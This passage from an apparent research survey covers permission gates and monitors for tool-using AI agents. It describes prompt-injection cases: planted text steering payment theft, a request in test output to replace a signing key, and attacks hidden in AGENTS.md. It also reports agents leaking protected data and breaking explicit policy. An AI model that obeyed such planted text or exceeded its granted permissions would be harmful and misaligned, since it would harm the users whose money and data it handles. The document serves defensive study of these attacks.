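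The best defense against a misleading answer is probably to show the user where each claim came from. A second model could also review the answer, but it could not easily detect a bad hotel recommendation without reading the same planted review. In tests by Millstone and colleagues, such a reviewer required 930 extra model calls, and its refusals sometimes replaced useful answers.

An agent's answer can also disclose private information. Redpanda's gate filters tool results, and Millstone and colleagues used simulated business software to test whether this prevents such disclosures. They counted a trial as a failure if protected data reached the agent or its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. The gate reduced failures from 57.6% of trials to 0.2%. The agent also did what the user asked less often, in 60.9% of trials, down from 79.1%, partly because the policy forbade some of what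 users asked for.

In four of 1,065 trials with the full gate, the answer contained a protected email address that the agent had never received. The agent had worked it out from the person's name and the usual format of the company's addresses. In another trial, the gate allowed the agent to search on a hidden email field, and the agent reported how many records matched each search, which revealed part of the field's contents. A gate could give only rough counts, refuse to count very small groups or limit the number of related searches, but Millstone and colleagues tested none of these.

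### What if the attacker stays within the permission?

A policy may allow more than the task needs. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses an AgentDojo task in which a landlord's notice raises the rent, so the agent has to change scheduled payment 7 from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker has planted text in the notice to get the agent to change payment 6, a Spotify subscription, so that the money goes to the attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a loose policy allows the theft along with the rent change.

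If the model ignores the planted text, a benchmark records a failed attack, even if the gate would have let the theft through. Ajar therefore presents the gate with calls that the agent never made and measures how many unnecessary ones it would allow:

leakage = weight of the unnecessary calls allowed ÷ weight of all the unnecessary calls tested

The weight is 1 for a harmless read and 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or another person. The measure is strict, since it counts even a balance check as unnecessary if the task doesn't require one.

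Sharma and colleagues tested five defenses, including Progent, CaMeL and the automatic classifier in Claude Code. Two of them had leakage scores within 0.009 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, but the one with slightly less leakage completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks, so a useful agent doesn't necessarily need a loose policy. An unnecessary permission does no harm until someone exploits it, and a company that measures leakage can find such permissions before an attacker does.

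An agent can misuse even the permissions its task needs. For example, an agent that is allowed to read a customer's file and write to a supplier can put private details from the file into the message. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that agents broke an explicit policy in this way in 40 of 90 test sessions. The paper proposes a monitor that checks each disclosure's purpose, destination and field. This is sensible for structured data but much harder to apply to a message the agent wrote in its own words.

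### Can harmless calls add up to a harmful one?

A user's task may include reading a private record and sending a message. A gate that checks each call separately can allow both, even if the message contains the record.

The simplest defense is to forbid harmful combinations of permissions. AgentCap does this, and a separate program checks the policy before anyone uses it. For a customer-service policy with eight permissions, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's program checked all 28 pairs and found no allowed pair that joined sensitive data with external communication. It also found that the agent could never delete a customer, because the forbidden combinations conflicted with the permissions that deletion required first. Such a ban would also stop an agent whose job is to read a private report and email the public part of it.

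Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe a gate that remembers what earlier calls returned. In their example, the agent may send the public part of a report to Alice once. A misled agent tries to send her the whole report:

1. The agent calls Read. Agenra allows the call and labels the result Confidential.
2. The agent calls Send with that result as the message. Agenra denies the call, because only Public text may go out by email.

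To do the task properly, the agent calls Sanitize after Read. Sanitize is ordinary code that copies only approved fields, and Agenra labels its output Public. The agent also looks up Alice's address in a designated directory. Agenra then applies this rule:

allow Send only if L = Public, p = Sanitize, r = a and n < 1

L is the label of the values the call uses, p is the tool that produced the message, r is the recipient, a is the address from the directory, and n is the number of sends so far. When the agent combines values, the result takes their most sensitive label, so a public summary with the original report attached is Confidential.

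Agenra counts the send before the email tool runs and doesn't restore the permission if the tool fails. This prevents a duplicate if the email went out despite an error message, but if it didn't go out, Alice gets nothing until someone grants a new permission.

Shivakumar and colleagues proved properties of the gate's core in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The proofs assume that:

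- the system handles one call at a time;
- it records every value that each tool uses;
- the original sources have the right labels;
- Sanitize really removes the private fields, and the directory has Alice's real address;
- the Python code that connects the core to the tools works correctly;
- every send goes through the gate.

The proofs also can't make up for a rule that someone forgot to put in the policy. An early version of the report policy didn't require the message to come from Sanitize, so the agent could have sent Alice unrelated public text. The corrected rule required the message to come from Sanitize, but another rule was needed to check what had been passed into Sanitize.

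Shivakumar and colleagues tested agents with the early policy. Without a guard, planted instructions led the models Qwen and Hermes to send the raw report in 15 and one of 20 trials, respectively. With Agenra, neither model sent it. A simpler handwritten guard did equally well, so these trials don't show that an agent needs Agenra's more complex design. Under attack, Qwen finished the user's task in only five of 20 trials and Hermes in ten, with or without a guard. Both finished it every time without an attack.

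Permissions that calls use up are also hard to maintain. If an agent has one permission to delete file B, followed by one to delete file A, it can delete A and then B. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file. Agenra uses the first permission that fits, so deleting A now uses up the only permission that covers B. The agent can no longer delete A and then B, but it can delete A twice. Agenra can check a proposed change for this problem. In a test with 51 changes, it approved all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. However, a change that preserves every workflow can still be dangerous, for example if it lets the agent send the report twice.

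Rules about earlier calls also need a reliable record of those calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules to recorded agent runs. One rule allowed a deletion only after an approval. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of the runs without an attack. In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs. AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so the rules treated every risky action as unapproved.

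A company that records its approvals could do better, provided an attacker can't influence the record. One line of planted text defeated a simple check of a value's source in at least 94% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by tying each value to the lookup that returned it, without missing more attacks or flagging more harmless runs.

### What if the permission changes before the call takes effect?

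*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software release. The owner approves the release, then withdraws the approval while the agent is still working. The publishing service confirms that the software hasn't changed since the approval, then publishes it.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about problems that the makers of three agent products had since fixed. In five, an approval still applied after something had changed, such as when someone rewrote an approved script before it ran. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover. Thirteen of the 17 concern one product, so the collection shows that these failures happen in real software but not how common they are.

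The reply is to check permission at the moment the service makes the change permanent, which Santos-Grueiro calls commit-time authorization. The service must find at least one complete justification J:

allow only if, for some J, G(J) ∧ P(J) ∧ D(J) ∧ B(J) ∧ E(J)

G means the approval is still in force, P means the facts it was based on are still true, D means any required earlier steps are complete, B means the approval covers exactly this action, and E means nobody has canceled this part of the workflow.

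All five conditions must hold for the same justification. Suppose one approval covers a change to version 7 of a support ticket. Someone then edits the ticket, creating version 8. The owner approves a change to version 8 but later withdraws that approval. A poorly designed check could combine the first approval, which is still in force, with the version number from the withdrawn one. It could then allow a change to version 8 that nobody currently approves, even though both pieces of information are genuine.

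The service also has to check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step, or the approval could lapse between them. This is harder when one service keeps the approvals and another makes the change. The approval service can then issue a short-lived reservation for one exact action, but an owner who withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued may be too late to stop the action.

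An agent could in principle notice the change on its own. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which the owner withdrew an approval or changed a relevant fact partway through, and instructed the models to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how often the agent completed the task with an unauthorized change when the service didn't check.

| Model | No signal | Agent could query the status | Agent received a notice |
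|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 17 of 27 | 0 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Fable's figures leave out runs that its provider refused. The first column makes the models look slightly worse than they should, because in many of its runs the agent had no way to read about the change. But a notice can arrive too late, so even the models that followed almost every notice need a service that checks each call.

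Santos-Grueiro tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet on coding tasks in which the owner had silently withdrawn approval for a release. The models published all 12 releases when the service didn't check approvals, and none of 12 when it did. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agent instead published to a test environment, for which it had separate approval. The instructions had named this alternative, so the refusal didn't end the task. Santos-Grueiro also tested LangChain's component for human approval, which doesn't recheck an approved call before running it. LangChain carried out all 28 changes that were no longer authorized. When a check was added, it refused all 28.

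The check added less than a millisecond on average to requests that took about 50 milliseconds, but it is more disruptive when many agents work on the same item. When 16 workers tried to change one item at once, only one succeeded, because the first change made the other workers' approvals out of date. Those workers would have needed fresh approval even if their changes didn't conflict. If an owner withdraws permission after an email has gone out, a later check can't undo the disclosure.

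### What if one call can run a whole program?

Coding agents often use a shell, a tool that runs commands on the user's computer. One shell command can start a program that reads files, changes them and contacts other computers. The gate may receive only the program's name, which is little help in predicting what the program will do.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) proposes CapScope, which gives each agent in a team its own permissions. In the paper's example, a developer asks for a fix to a program's login code. A coordinating agent asks one sub-agent, the runner, to run the tests and another, the patcher, to edit the code. The test output contains a planted request to replace the key that the program uses to sign login tokens. With the attacker's key in place, the attacker could forge those tokens.

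The key is in an ordinary source file, and the repair requires permission to edit source files. A single policy for the whole task would therefore let the runner replace the key. CapScope separates the permissions like this:

1. Before any agent reads the files, a language model receives only the developer's request and the file names. It proposes permissions for the whole task, and ordinary code checks them and fixes them as the upper limit.
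2. The coordinator requests permissions for each sub-agent, and CapScope grants only those within the limit. The runner may read the tests and run pytest, a program that runs tests. The patcher may edit source files.
3. The runner reads the planted request and proposes replacing the key. CapScope refuses, because the runner has no permission to edit files.

Unlike AgentCap, CapScope can also narrow the resource for a sub-agent, for example from a whole folder to one file.

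Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small repairs to Python programs. They placed attacks in five kinds of text that agents read, including source comments and test output, and ran each of four permission systems 75 times.

| Permission system | Attacks carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
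| One policy for the whole task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions barely helped, because the attacks relied on actions that would be normal in another task. CapScope stopped far more attacks than the single policy did and completed just as many repairs. This is good evidence for separate permissions, though it comes from one model, qwen3.5-flash, and very small programs.

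CapScope runs took more than twice as long on average as runs with unrestricted agents, which is a serious drawback. This was partly because five runs reached the 15-minute limit. Agents also often repeated a call after a refusal. A person watching the agent might have stopped it sooner, but the tests allowed no human intervention.

CapScope failed to complete seven repairs, but only two failed because an upper limit was too narrow. In two others, the runner proposed the right edit, but the coordinator didn't pass it to the patcher. In the remaining three, the programs passed their tests, but the runs timed out.

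All three successful attacks came from AGENTS.md, an instruction file the agent loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that a sub-agent may receive broader permission than it needs, and that planted text can influence which permissions the coordinator requests. The upper limit on permissions still applies, but it includes everything any agent on the team might need.

CapScope also can't control what a permitted program does once it starts. For example, pytest runs the project's code, some of which an attacker may have contributed. The best defense is to run the command in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and network connections a program can use. If the sandbox blocks the network, a malicious test can't send the developer's files to an attacker.

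CapScope and a sandbox work well together. CapScope can distinguish the patcher's repair from the runner's attempt to replace a key, which a sandbox that lets the team edit source files can't do by itself. The search commands that CapScope allows may read files outside an agent's permitted folders, so a company that needs to keep those files private has to restrict access to them in the sandbox too.

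### Does every effect pass through the gate?

All these protections assume complete mediation, meaning that no protected action can bypass the check. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that an attacker can't avoid AgentCap's tool interface, and Santos-Grueiro's proofs require every protected change to go through the service that checks it. Developers can break this assumption if they make mistakes when building or connecting the gate, the tools or the services.

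Developers can make the assumption more realistic by denying any operation that the gate doesn't understand. Millstone and colleagues require this when the software that translates calls for their gate omits an operation or field that matters to the policy, unless another control covers it. Their released prototype handles complete requests and responses, but responses that arrive in pieces need separate protection.
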